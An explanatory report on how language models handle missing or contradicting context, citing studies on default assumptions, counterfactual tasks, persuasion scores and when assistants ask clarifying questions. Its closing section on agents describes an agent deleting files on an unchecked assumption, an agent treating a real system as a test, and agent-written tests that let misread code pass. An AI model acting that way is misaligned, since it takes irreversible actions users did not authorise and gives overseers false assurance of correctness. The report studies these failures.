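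To estimate it, they divide a human dataset into blocks of N people, train the conventional model on each block and test it on everyone else. They repeat this with larger blocks until the conventional model's error is as low as the language model's.

They applied the measure to GPT-4's predictions about participants in a long-running American household survey. To match GPT-4, a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, would need data from at least 590 people for homeownership, 41 for drinking, 17 for hourly wages and one for smoking. These are the lower ends of 95% intervals. Yet GPT-4's error rates for smoking and homeownership were almost the same, at 23% and 24%. The smoking figure is probably so low because most people don't smoke, so predicting "non-smoker" for everyone is already hard to beat. An error rate is therefore a poor guide to a simulation's value without a comparison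 of this kind.

Gao and colleagues also extend the measure to treatment effects, the version needed for a simulated experiment. This version requires human data in which the treatment was randomly assigned, or at least unrelated to other influences on the outcome after controlling for the recorded characteristics.

For the corrections to the demand experiment, a rough version of the measure compares the model's error with the error of estimating each purchase rate from a few real answers. If half of all customers would buy, an estimate from one answer per price would be off by 0.5 on average, from two by 0.25 and from twelve by 0.113. The blinded GPT-4o-mini had an error of 0.532, slightly worse than one answer per price. Revealing the design made it more accurate than one answer but less accurate than two. The best fine-tuned version was about as accurate as twelve answers per price, which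 would take roughly 130 participants in a survey where each person sees every product at one of 11 prices, but its training had already used answers from 991 participants.

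## Whether stating the setting overrides the default

Adding "I work in India" to the leave question supplies the missing fact, but the answer improves only if the model uses it. If the model treats the sentence as evidence, the sentence has to compete with the default. Bayes' rule can be written as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often people in each setting would write the same words. Suppose a model gives the default setting odds of 99 to 1, and the prompt contains a clue that is 20 times as common in the other setting. The odds become 99/20, or 4.95 to 1, so the default still has a probability of 4.95/5.95, or 83%. Reducing it to 5% would take a likelihood ratio of 99 × 19 = 1,881.

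An explicit statement should easily exceed that threshold. If one in ten employees in India mentions the country, and one in a million elsewhere mistakenly claims to work there, the ratio is 100,000 to 1 and the default keeps about 0.1% of the probability. An instruction such as "use base 9" should count for even more because it defines the task, so it doesn't matter how rare base 9 is in other texts.

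Stating the setting can still fail to override the default for at least two reasons. First, the model may treat the statement as a mistake. When a famous puzzle appears with one word changed, for example, the writer may have misquoted it. If people who mean the original puzzle write the changed word one twentieth as often as people who mean the change, the word favors the changed puzzle by only 20 to 1, and the default is still 83% likely. Second, the model may register the setting but follow a procedure it learned for the default. A clearer statement would help with the first problem but not the second, because the model would still lack the skill that the stated setting requires.

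### Arithmetic in another base and other changed rules

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) gives the example of adding 75 and 48 in base 9. Five plus eight is thirteen, which is 14 in base 9, so the last digit is 4 and the 1 carries. Seven plus four plus the carried one is twelve, which is 13 in base 9, so the answer is 134. A model that defaults to base 10 answers 123.

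Wu, Qiu and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They changed the rules of 11 tasks and stated the new rules in the prompt. The tasks included arithmetic in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and three other models of the time mostly did better than chance under the new rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones.

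To test whether the models had understood the new rules, Wu and colleagues added a simpler question to each task. For base 9, they asked which whole number comes after a given one. If a model gives 10 as the number after 8 but gets a sum wrong, it has understood the base but failed to apply it. The experiment on the assumed date found a similar gap. OLMo 2 could repeat the year in its prompt but seldom used the matching verb tense.

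Newer models can do such sums at least some of the time. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the 2023 prompt and prints a sample answer that correctly adds 66 and 50 in base 7 to get 146, where base 10 would give 116. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on sums and products in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt sometimes differed greatly in how many problems they solved at least once.

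When testing whether a model follows a stated setting, it matters whether its errors are random or systematic. Suppose a model gets half of its base-7 sums right. If it has an even chance of success on every sum, 32 attempts at each will almost certainly produce at least one right answer per sum. If it always treats the same half of the sums as base 10, it will keep getting those wrong however many attempts it makes.

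Small models still lose a lot of accuracy when a rule contradicts what they have learned. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems with contrary-to-fact rules, and a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Their written reasoning suggested that they were reciting familiar knowledge instead of applying the new rule.

But a model can also fail on an unfamiliar task without a default interfering. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested a model that recognised well-known games by name. When they gave it unnamed tables of payoffs, it solved 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. The tables contained everything the model needed, so it more likely failed because it lacked a general method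 than because it relied on a default. Training on games with two and three options raised success on games with five to seven options from 2% to 61%.

Scores under the usual rules help separate these explanations. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) asked image generators to follow altered physical rules, such as gravity that pulls sideways. Most scored poorly, but the models that followed normal rules better often followed the altered ones better too, so part of the problem was a lack of general ability. The type of wrong answer also helps. Answering the base-9 sum with 123 suggests that the model defaulted to base 10, while 135 looks like an arithmetic mistake.

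### Puzzles with one condition changed

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model might read a stated condition as a mistake. They altered 84 competition-style mathematics problems and wrote 80 variants of ten well-known puzzles. In the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence, each pair of rabbits keeps producing new pairs. One variant says that the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the Fibonacci answer. In another case, the prompt said that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and a model treated this as a typing error.

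The table shows results for four models that can run with or without reasoning. A separate language model judged both the puzzle answers and whether the early part of each response accounted for the stated conditions.

| Model | Correct, no reasoning | Correct, with reasoning | Conditions registered, no reasoning | Conditions registered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
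| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |

With reasoning on, the Qwen models identified the conditions more often but solved far fewer puzzles. Reasoning gave them more opportunity to dismiss a condition they had already identified correctly. Gemini showed no such effect, so it isn't inevitable. All four models date from the first half of 2025, and newer versions have replaced them. There were also only ten underlying puzzles, so a few especially hard ones could account for much of the difference.

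Qwen3-32B solved 29.6% of the altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. When Jang and colleagues added a note that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow it as written, the figure rose to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording. The margins of error were about 7 points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. Cutting off the reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised the score further, to 51.5%, but lowered the score on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%, so a developer would need to know in advance which problems are unusual to use this method.

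### Pictures of familiar things with a part added or removed

The most recent models in these tests were given images, where the unusual fact is visible instead of written. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was normal, and the other showed something with the wrong number of a part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to count that part.

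The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of the errors matched the default. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. A normal picture can't show whether a model counted a rabbit's ears or remembered how many rabbits have, because both give the right answer.

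The models wrongly gave the usual number more often when a part was missing, such as a dog's fourth leg, than when there were extra parts (about two thirds of cases versus 22% to 36%). A missing part may be a weaker signal than an extra one, which would make a default harder to override by taking something away.

Next, the researchers warned the models that some pictures were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The main test ran with reasoning off, but turning it on for four open-weight models added only 3.8 points. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found an even larger gap between unaltered and altered pictures. Five models identified and counted everything correctly in the unaltered ones but averaged 17% on the altered ones, such as an Adidas logo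 with a fourth stripe. The two studies used different pictures, so the higher score in 2026 doesn't measure progress.

These failures involve perception as well as defaults, and a warning that counts may be unusual is less specific than a sentence naming the country. Still, the failures show that a general instruction to ignore expectations is a weak correction.

### Measuring how far a statement moves the answer

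A changed answer is a crude sign that a statement had an effect, because the probabilities can move a long way before the most likely answer changes. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the whole shift. If s is the added sentence and y an answer, their persuasion score is

Σ P(y|s, q) log [P(y|s, q) / P(y|q)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if the sentence changes nothing. But it doesn't show whether the answer moved in the right direction, so Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, propose a targeted score:

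W(P(·|q), σ) − W(P(·|s, q), σ)

σ is the distribution of answers the user wants, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between answers. The score is the distance from σ before the sentence minus the distance after it. In the simplest version, there is one right answer and the score is the increase in its probability.

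Suppose two models start with the same assumptions about the leave question, and the employee adds "I work in Pune". The figures are invented.

| Case | US answer | UK answer | Indian answer | Persuasion score | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country given | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Model A, after the sentence | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| Model B, after the sentence | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.44 | −0.05 |

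The sentence changed both models' answers by a similar amount, but only model A's shifted to the right country. Model A's targeted score is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75.

Nguyen and colleagues also let the user set penalties so that near misses count for less. That suits a film rating, where 8 is close to 9, but it could mislead here. If the penalty is the error in weeks, with entitlements of 10, 40 and 30 weeks, model B starts an average of 16.5 weeks from the Indian figure and ends 10 weeks away. Its score is then positive even though it applies British rules to an employee in Pune.

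A model can use the sentence and still get a low score if its default was already mostly right. For example, if an employee writes "I work in Chicago" and the probability of the American answer rises from 0.75 to 0.99, the score is only 0.24. An auditor should therefore report the final probability beside the score. Both measures also require a fixed list of answers and access to their probabilities. In practice, both groups of researchers looked only at the next token.

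### When the default is strong

The odds calculation predicts that the same sentence will have less effect where the model's prior is stronger. Du and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of small open models without post-training. They asked about 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, for both real and invented names, and put statements about the answer before each question. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, answers about real names moved significantly less than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. Answers also tended to move less when the name and its true answer often appeared together in the training text, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

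Words with an everyday meaning can have a strong default too. Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to place sentences from British party manifestos on a scale from left to right, with and without an extensive technical definition of those terms. On average, the definition moved the ratings only 0.011 closer to those of experts on social issues and 0.016 closer on economic ones, where 1 would be a shift across the whole scale. Five rated examples moved the social ratings 0.062 closer to the experts' but the economic ratings 0.072 further away. Researchers often paste a codebook into a prompt and trust the model to adopt its definitions. This result suggests that they should check whether it does.

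The position of a statement can also matter. In a test with ten film reviews, nine positive and one negative, the negative review had more influence in first or last place than in the middle. The most probable rating alone didn't reveal this pattern. Putting the country at the beginning or end of a long prompt may therefore be safer.

A number in the prompt can have no effect on a model's estimate or almost fully determine it. In an anchoring experiment, Bose gave gpt-oss-120B an arbitrary number before asking it to estimate a quantity. The anchoring index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimate changes by as much as the number does. For people it is about 0.49. For general-knowledge questions, the model's median index was exactly 0 under all six combinations of persona and prompt wording. For invented quantities, such as facts about made-up commodities, the median was between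 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the number.

Bose points out that the second result may be rational, because the number was the only information available about an invented quantity. A simple model of estimation shows how one rule could produce both results. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, the best estimate gives the new number a weight of

w = v / (v + a)

where v is the variance of the model's own belief and a is the variance of the error it expects in the number. Suppose it expects the number to be off by about 10 units, so a is 100. If it already knows the quantity to within about 1 unit, w is 1/101, or 1%. If it knows it only to within 100 units, w is 10,000/10,100, or 99%.

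The human figure of 0.49 would correspond to partial knowledge, which the experiment didn't test in the model. The experiment covered only one model. In 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities, the model rejected a very small anchor and gave an enormous number instead. The result doesn't show that a model will ignore an explicit instruction about something it knows, since a model that knows the answer should ignore an arbitrary number.

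### Some attributes are harder to adapt to

Even when a model uses what the prompt says about the user, it may serve some users better than others. Malaviya and colleagues repeated their test of default answers, but told GPT-4o each possible value of an attribute in turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how well each answer suited the user it was written for. For each query, the researchers subtracted the lowest rating from the highest, so ratings of 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2 for five levels of expertise would give a difference of 3.

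The differences were largest for length, level of detail, gender and age group. GPT-4o often gave answers that were too simple or too wordy for the user described. Answers that suit everyone equally badly score zero, so a difference of zero isn't necessarily good. The measure also depends on the two most extreme ratings, so one error by the judge can inflate it. The researchers didn't check the judge's ratings against human ratings.

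Models also differ in how much they gain from such information. When neither model had any information about the user, human judges slightly preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o. When the models and judges all received the same description of the user, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%, with the rest tied. A ranking based on queries that omit the setting is therefore a poor guide for someone who plans to state it.

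### Changing only the stated setting

A practical check is to keep the prompt the same, change only the stated setting, and see whether the answer changes as it should. The settings must have different right answers, and the tester must know what they are. For the leave question, with correct answers of 10, 40 and 30 weeks, the results might look like this:

| Told "United States" | Told "United Kingdom" | Told "India" | Likely explanation |
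|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 30 | The model uses the stated country |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | It keeps its default whatever the prompt says |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | It uses the country for British employees but not for Indian ones |
| 10 | 39 | 26 | It uses the country but has wrong or outdated rules |

The first column can't distinguish between these cases, so the test needs at least one setting that the model wouldn't assume by itself, preferably a rare one. Each version also needs several answers, because a default that appears in only one answer out of five is easy to miss.

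If the answer stays at 10 weeks for India, the tester can add the question "Which country's rules apply?" to the same prompt. A wrong reply suggests that the model missed or overrode the stated country, so it may help to state it more prominently or note that it is deliberate. If the reply is "India" but the figure is still American, the model has identified the country but not applied its rule. Putting the Indian rule in the prompt would then leave the model less to recall, and would also correct an outdated figure. The tester should then repeat the check, since a model can override a stated rule too.

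The check should include a change that doesn't affect the right answer, such as moving the employee from Pune to Mumbai. If the number of weeks changes, the model is reacting to the mention of a detail, as in focalism, and its different answers for different countries may not show that it is applying their rules.

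## Choosing whether to answer, ask or state the assumption

An employee who doesn't know that leave rules differ between countries has no reason to name one. The assistant can answer for its default country, ask where the employee works, answer and state the assumption, or give the figures for several countries. The best choice depends on how likely the default is to be wrong, how much a wrong answer would harm the employee, and how much a question would inconvenience them.

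### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the default is wrong, L the cost of a wrong answer and A the cost of asking. If the reply to the question settles the matter, the assistant should ask when

p × L > A

Suppose a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes of the employee's time and a question takes 1 minute. If the default is right 90% of the time, answering without asking wastes 0.10 × 20 = 2 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If the default is right 97% of the time, the average loss is only 0.6 minutes, so the assistant should just answer. The two choices take the same time on average when the default is right 95% of the time.

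In the leave example, an American answer is wrong for 60% of the users, so its average loss is 12. Asking would be better even if a wrong answer were only twice as bad as a question.

The 60% comes from the target distribution, π(c), which may be unavailable to the model. If the model uses its own assumed distribution, with 75% on the United States, it estimates a 25% chance of error and an expected loss of 5 from answering, which is still enough to justify a question. But if post-training has raised the United States' share to 99%, the estimated loss falls to 0.2 and the model answers at once, while the true expected loss is still 12. A strong default therefore makes a question less likely, whether or not the default suits the users.

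The model may still answer wrongly after asking, because the employee misunderstands the question or because the model learns the country but applies the wrong rule. If the chance of this is r, the condition becomes (p − r) × L > A. If the default is right 90% of the time and answers after a question are right 94% of the time, the gain from asking is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, which is less than A.

### Stating the assumption or covering several settings

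"In the United States you get 10 weeks; tell me if you work elsewhere" saves the employee a round of questions when the default is right. When it is wrong, the sentence helps only if the employee notices. Suppose that reading it costs 0.1, that 90% of employees for whom the default is wrong notice the mistake, and that correcting it costs them 1, the same as answering a question. The average cost is then

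0.1 + p × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.1 + 2.9p

| Chance that the default is wrong | Answer without comment | Answer and state the assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 3% | 0.60 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 60% | 12.00 | 1.84 | 1 |

With these figures, stating the assumption is the best of the three options when the default is wrong between about 0.6% and 31% of the time. The upper limit depends on how many people notice a wrong assumption. If only half do, asking is better once the default is wrong more than 8.6% of the time. Most people will notice the wrong country, but fewer will notice a mistake in "assuming you are the primary carer", because they may not know whether they qualify.

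Wang and Suresh recommend either asking for the location or stating which place the answer covers. They cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI-generated guidance that applied American tax rules to their clients, an error that a client could have spotted if the guidance had named the country. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* has a sample instruction for legal, financial, compliance and safety-sensitive answers. The instruction tells the model to reread its answer for unstated assumptions and state them, which the model can do only for assumptions it recognises.

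Covering several settings avoids the second round and the risk that the employee overlooks a wrong assumption. "10 weeks in the United States, 40 in the United Kingdom and 30 in India" takes a few seconds to read. If each extra country adds a burden of 0.15, the two here add 0.3, far less than a question. With eight countries, the seven extra ones add 1.05, which is more than a question. The number of cases also multiplies when several facts are missing. Three countries, two kinds of parent and two versions of the rules make 12 possible answers, and asking about the country reduces them to four.

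### How often models ask

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models ask when a question lacks something essential. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, first in full and then without the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same, so a model that named another chief's tribe was usually marked wrong.

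The models asked for clarification or refused on 33.7% of the shortened questions. Among the questions they answered, the error rate was 39.1% for the full versions and 52.0% for the shortened ones.

| Model | Asked or refused when information was missing | Errors, full question | Errors, shortened question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% |
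| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% |

The two error rates cover different questions because each model chose which ones to answer. A fairer comparison uses the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions. Removing the information turned 97 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, which raised the error rate by 16 percentage points. If the penalty is 20 for a wrong answer and 1 for asking, having the missing information would reduce the average penalty by about 3.3 per case, so the models should have asked more often. Asking would increase the average penalty only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about six times the penalty for asking.

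These figures may not carry over to ordinary chats. The system prompt called for accurate, concise answers, which may have discouraged questions, and the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Some shortened questions still contained enough clues to identify the answer. Asking was the only sensible response to the others, so an average over both kinds understates how often the models should have asked.

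The models rarely stated what they assumed. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions (5.7%) named an assumed subject or mentioned that something was missing. This count comes from a simple text search, which may have missed unusual wordings. Readers also got little warning from the tone of the answers. The models used phrases such as "I think" in 27.3% of wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

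Sadi and colleagues' two raters agreed closely with each other, but both labeled requests for the missing information as attempted answers, usually wrong ones. An audit of the labels moved 238 such replies to shortened questions into a separate category. Those replies make up all but one of the cases behind the 33.7%, so without the audit the study would have found that models almost never ask for clarification.

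Automatic grading can make the same mistake. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a question, guessing never lowers a model's score. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and others that such scoring encourages models to make things up. A test that followed the decision rule would deduct more for a wrong answer than for a question, in proportion to how bad each is for the user.

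A model can sometimes avoid the choice by wording its answer so that the missing fact doesn't matter. In another part of the study, the same five models filled in a blank that referred to a doctor, an engineer, a nurse or a teacher whose gender the sentence didn't specify. In 74.2% of cases they used "they" or no pronoun. When they chose between "he" and "she", they used "she" for the nurse 117 times out of 118 and "he" for the engineer 73 times out of 74. The neutral wording avoided a wrong guess about the person but didn't remove the association between job and gender. Neutral wording works for pronouns because the sentence loses nothing. The equivalent answer to the leave question, "it depends on your country", is true but useless unless the model adds a question or a list of figures.

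### Why a model with one reading doesn't ask

Some coding assistants decide whether to ask by sampling several programs and checking whether they behave differently. Richter and Papadakis simulated this kind of dialogue with GPT-4.1-mini, following a design from an earlier system called ClarifyGPT:

1. The model writes up to ten programs for the task.
2. If the programs behave differently, the model asks a question about the difference.
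3. A second language model, which knows the intended program, answers as the user would.
4. The answer goes into the task description, and the model writes new programs.
5. When all the programs agree, the dialogue ends and the user gets one of them.

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the success rate rose from 36.4% without questions to 46.8% after one question and 51.3% after about four. The success rate on the original tasks was 75.8%, so asking questions recovered a little over a third of the loss caused by ambiguity.

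| Tasks | Before any question | After the dialogue | Original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

The dialogues did best on HumanEval, where they recovered 11.5 of the 12.7 points lost. HumanEval's example inputs and outputs fill some of the gaps.

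Semantic collapse accounts for much of the remaining gap. When every sample adopts the same reading, the programs agree, so the procedure returns one without asking a question. On the ambiguous tasks, it returned a wrong program this way in 23.0% of cases, nearly half of the 48.7% that ended in failure. The procedure estimates the decision rule's p from disagreement among the model's samples. If the model always makes the same wrong assumption, that estimate is zero and the procedure never asks, however serious the error would be.

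In the other failures, the model had asked at least one question. Richter and Papadakis explain that the model can only ask about differences between the programs it has produced. In the task that asks for the maximum of a mixed list, suppose every program returns the largest number of any kind, but some crash on an empty list. The model would ask what to do with an empty list. Once the user answered, the programs would agree, but they would all still return the largest number of any kind, when the user wanted the largest whole number.

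Richter and Papadakis also report that the share of ambiguous tasks with matching but wrong programs more than doubled during the dialogues. Because a dialogue ends only when the programs agree, every failure ends with matching wrong programs, so the increase doesn't show that questions do harm.

Real users could do worse than the simulated one, because they may not know the answer to a technical question, or better, because they may volunteer a fact they weren't asked for. The more basic remedy is to choose questions without relying on disagreement among the model's sampled answers. A company that knows its leave rules vary by country can make its chatbot get the user's country before answering any question about benefits. This works even if every sampled answer would have assumed the user was in the United States.

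### The cost of asking too often

Asking every time is wasteful when the default is nearly always right. Suppose employees send 1,000 questions and the default is wrong for 100 of them. With the same costs as before, answering every question without comment costs 2,000 and asking every time costs 1,000. Now suppose the assistant asks in 80 of the 100 cases where the default is wrong and in 90 of the 900 where it is right. It asks 170 questions and gives 20 wrong answers, for a total cost of 570. If it asked in 450 of the 900 instead, the total would be 930, only 70 less than asking every time.

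The models in the study by Sadi and colleagues showed little sign of asking too much. They failed to answer only 12 of 710 full questions, and nine of those came from multiple-choice tests whose options the prompt had left out. But these were short factual questions with nothing else to ask about. A request to plan a trip or write a report leaves dozens of small details open, so a model that looks for gaps will find many to ask about. When Malaviya and colleagues had people rate follow-up questions written by models, the majority judged about a quarter of them unimportant, which means a user would have to read about four questions for every three useful ones.

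Small gaps can add up. Suppose an answer rests on five independent assumptions, each 97% reliable, and any error spoils it. Suppose also that a question scores 1 for inconvenience and a spoiled answer scores 20. No single assumption justifies a question, but the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, so the average inconvenience of answering without asking is 2.8. Five separate questions would score 5. One message covering all five points is worthwhile if it scores below 2.8, and a sentence listing the assumptions would probably score lower still.

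A model that remembers the reply can ask once and use it for later answers. If an employee asks 20 questions about benefits over the years and the country stays the same, the burden of asking once is 0.05 per answer, and asking is worthwhile if the default is wrong more than 0.25% of the time. But the stored country can become a new default assumption. An employee in Chicago may be asking for a colleague in Pune, or may have moved. Under OpenAI's current rules, as summarised in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), models should use what they know about a user but not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request.

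### Developers' published rules

Those rules are part of the Model Spec, which OpenAI calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company has revised its advice on missing information several times. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate" as a guideline in the February 2025 version. Guidelines are the weakest type of rule, and the context of a conversation can override them. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) applied the idea to actions, telling the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and to ask about them as appropriate.

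OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. According to Mowshowitz, a model that receives an ambiguous question should cover all the readings if it can, ask for clarification as needed, and check with users who might not stand by their request on reflection. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant that assumes the employee's country without saying so makes a small decision of this kind.

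The phrases "when appropriate" and "as needed" require the model to estimate the chance of an error and the downsides of asking and of not asking. A model with a strong default will underestimate the chance of an error, so it may not ask even if it follows the Spec faithfully. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A developer who needs the assistant to ask should test whether it does.

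Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an appeal to character and virtue. The difference may matter less than it sounds when a prompt leaves out information, because a rule to ask "when appropriate" also relies on the model's judgement. A firm rule, such as always asking for the country before giving tax advice, would be easier to test but would produce needless questions.

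The instructions that a developer adds can matter more than either document. In Wang and Suresh's audit, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the demand for a single answer made most English answers settle on American rules. A developer who makes that demand may therefore remove caution that the model would otherwise have shown. The system prompt is also the easiest place to supply missing facts. A company can tell the chatbot which countries its employees work in, or pass on each employee's country from the personnel system, so that the chatbot doesn't have to ask.

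### When an assumption becomes an action

An agent is a model that acts through software, for example by editing files, running code or sending messages. If a chatbot assumes the wrong country when an employee asks about leave, the employee can still check the figure before relying on it, but an agent may already have submitted the leave request.

The October 2025 Model Spec gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The user may only have wanted them sorted. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure the user wants the files deleted, a wrong deletion does 1,000 units of harm, and asking does 5 because the user has left the desk. Deleting does 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units of harm on average, which is more than asking does, so the assistant should ask, even though its assumption is more reliable than the 95% that was enough for the leave question.

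It would be better for the model to move the files into a folder and tell the user where they are. A user who wanted them deleted then has to empty the folder, an inconvenience of perhaps 1, and one who didn't has to move them back, an inconvenience of perhaps 2. The average is about 1. Moving the files works like stating an assumption, because the user can correct the mistake afterwards. Writing "I assumed you wanted these deleted" does not help if the files are gone when the user reads it.

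A prompt may leave unstated whether the task is real. Developers test agents in simulated environments, and an agent may mistake a real system for one of these. The 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. The decision rule supports this default. If an agent is 99% sure that it is in a test, but carelessness in a real system would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from carelessness is 10 units, while unnecessary care in a test does very little harm. Mowshowitz objects that the wording should cover all effects of an action, not only side effects. The same revision of the Spec also lowered the general rule on controlling and communicating side effects to a level that users can explicitly override.

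Long tasks make the problem worse because the assumptions accumulate. If an agent makes 20 independent assumptions that are each 99% reliable, the chance that at least one is wrong is 18%. Later steps also build on earlier ones, so an error in the first step may force the agent to redo everything. But stopping to ask delays the work more than it would in a chat, since the agent may sit idle until the user returns. It is therefore better for the agent to ask at the start about facts that many steps depend on, and again just before any action that the user can't undo.

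Tests can miss a misreading of the task when the same agent writes both the code and the tests. If an agent is asked for the function that should return the largest whole number in a mixed list, but reads the task as "the largest number", its function will return 7.5 for a list containing 3, 7.5 and a piece of text. The user wanted 3, but the agent's tests will also check for 7.5, so the function will pass. Richter and Papadakis expect the problem to be greater in complex projects, where repeated sampling costs more. There, other code uses the function's result, and the misreading may first appear as an error somewhere else. If the user wrote a few examples of correct output before the agent started, they would expose the misreading at once.
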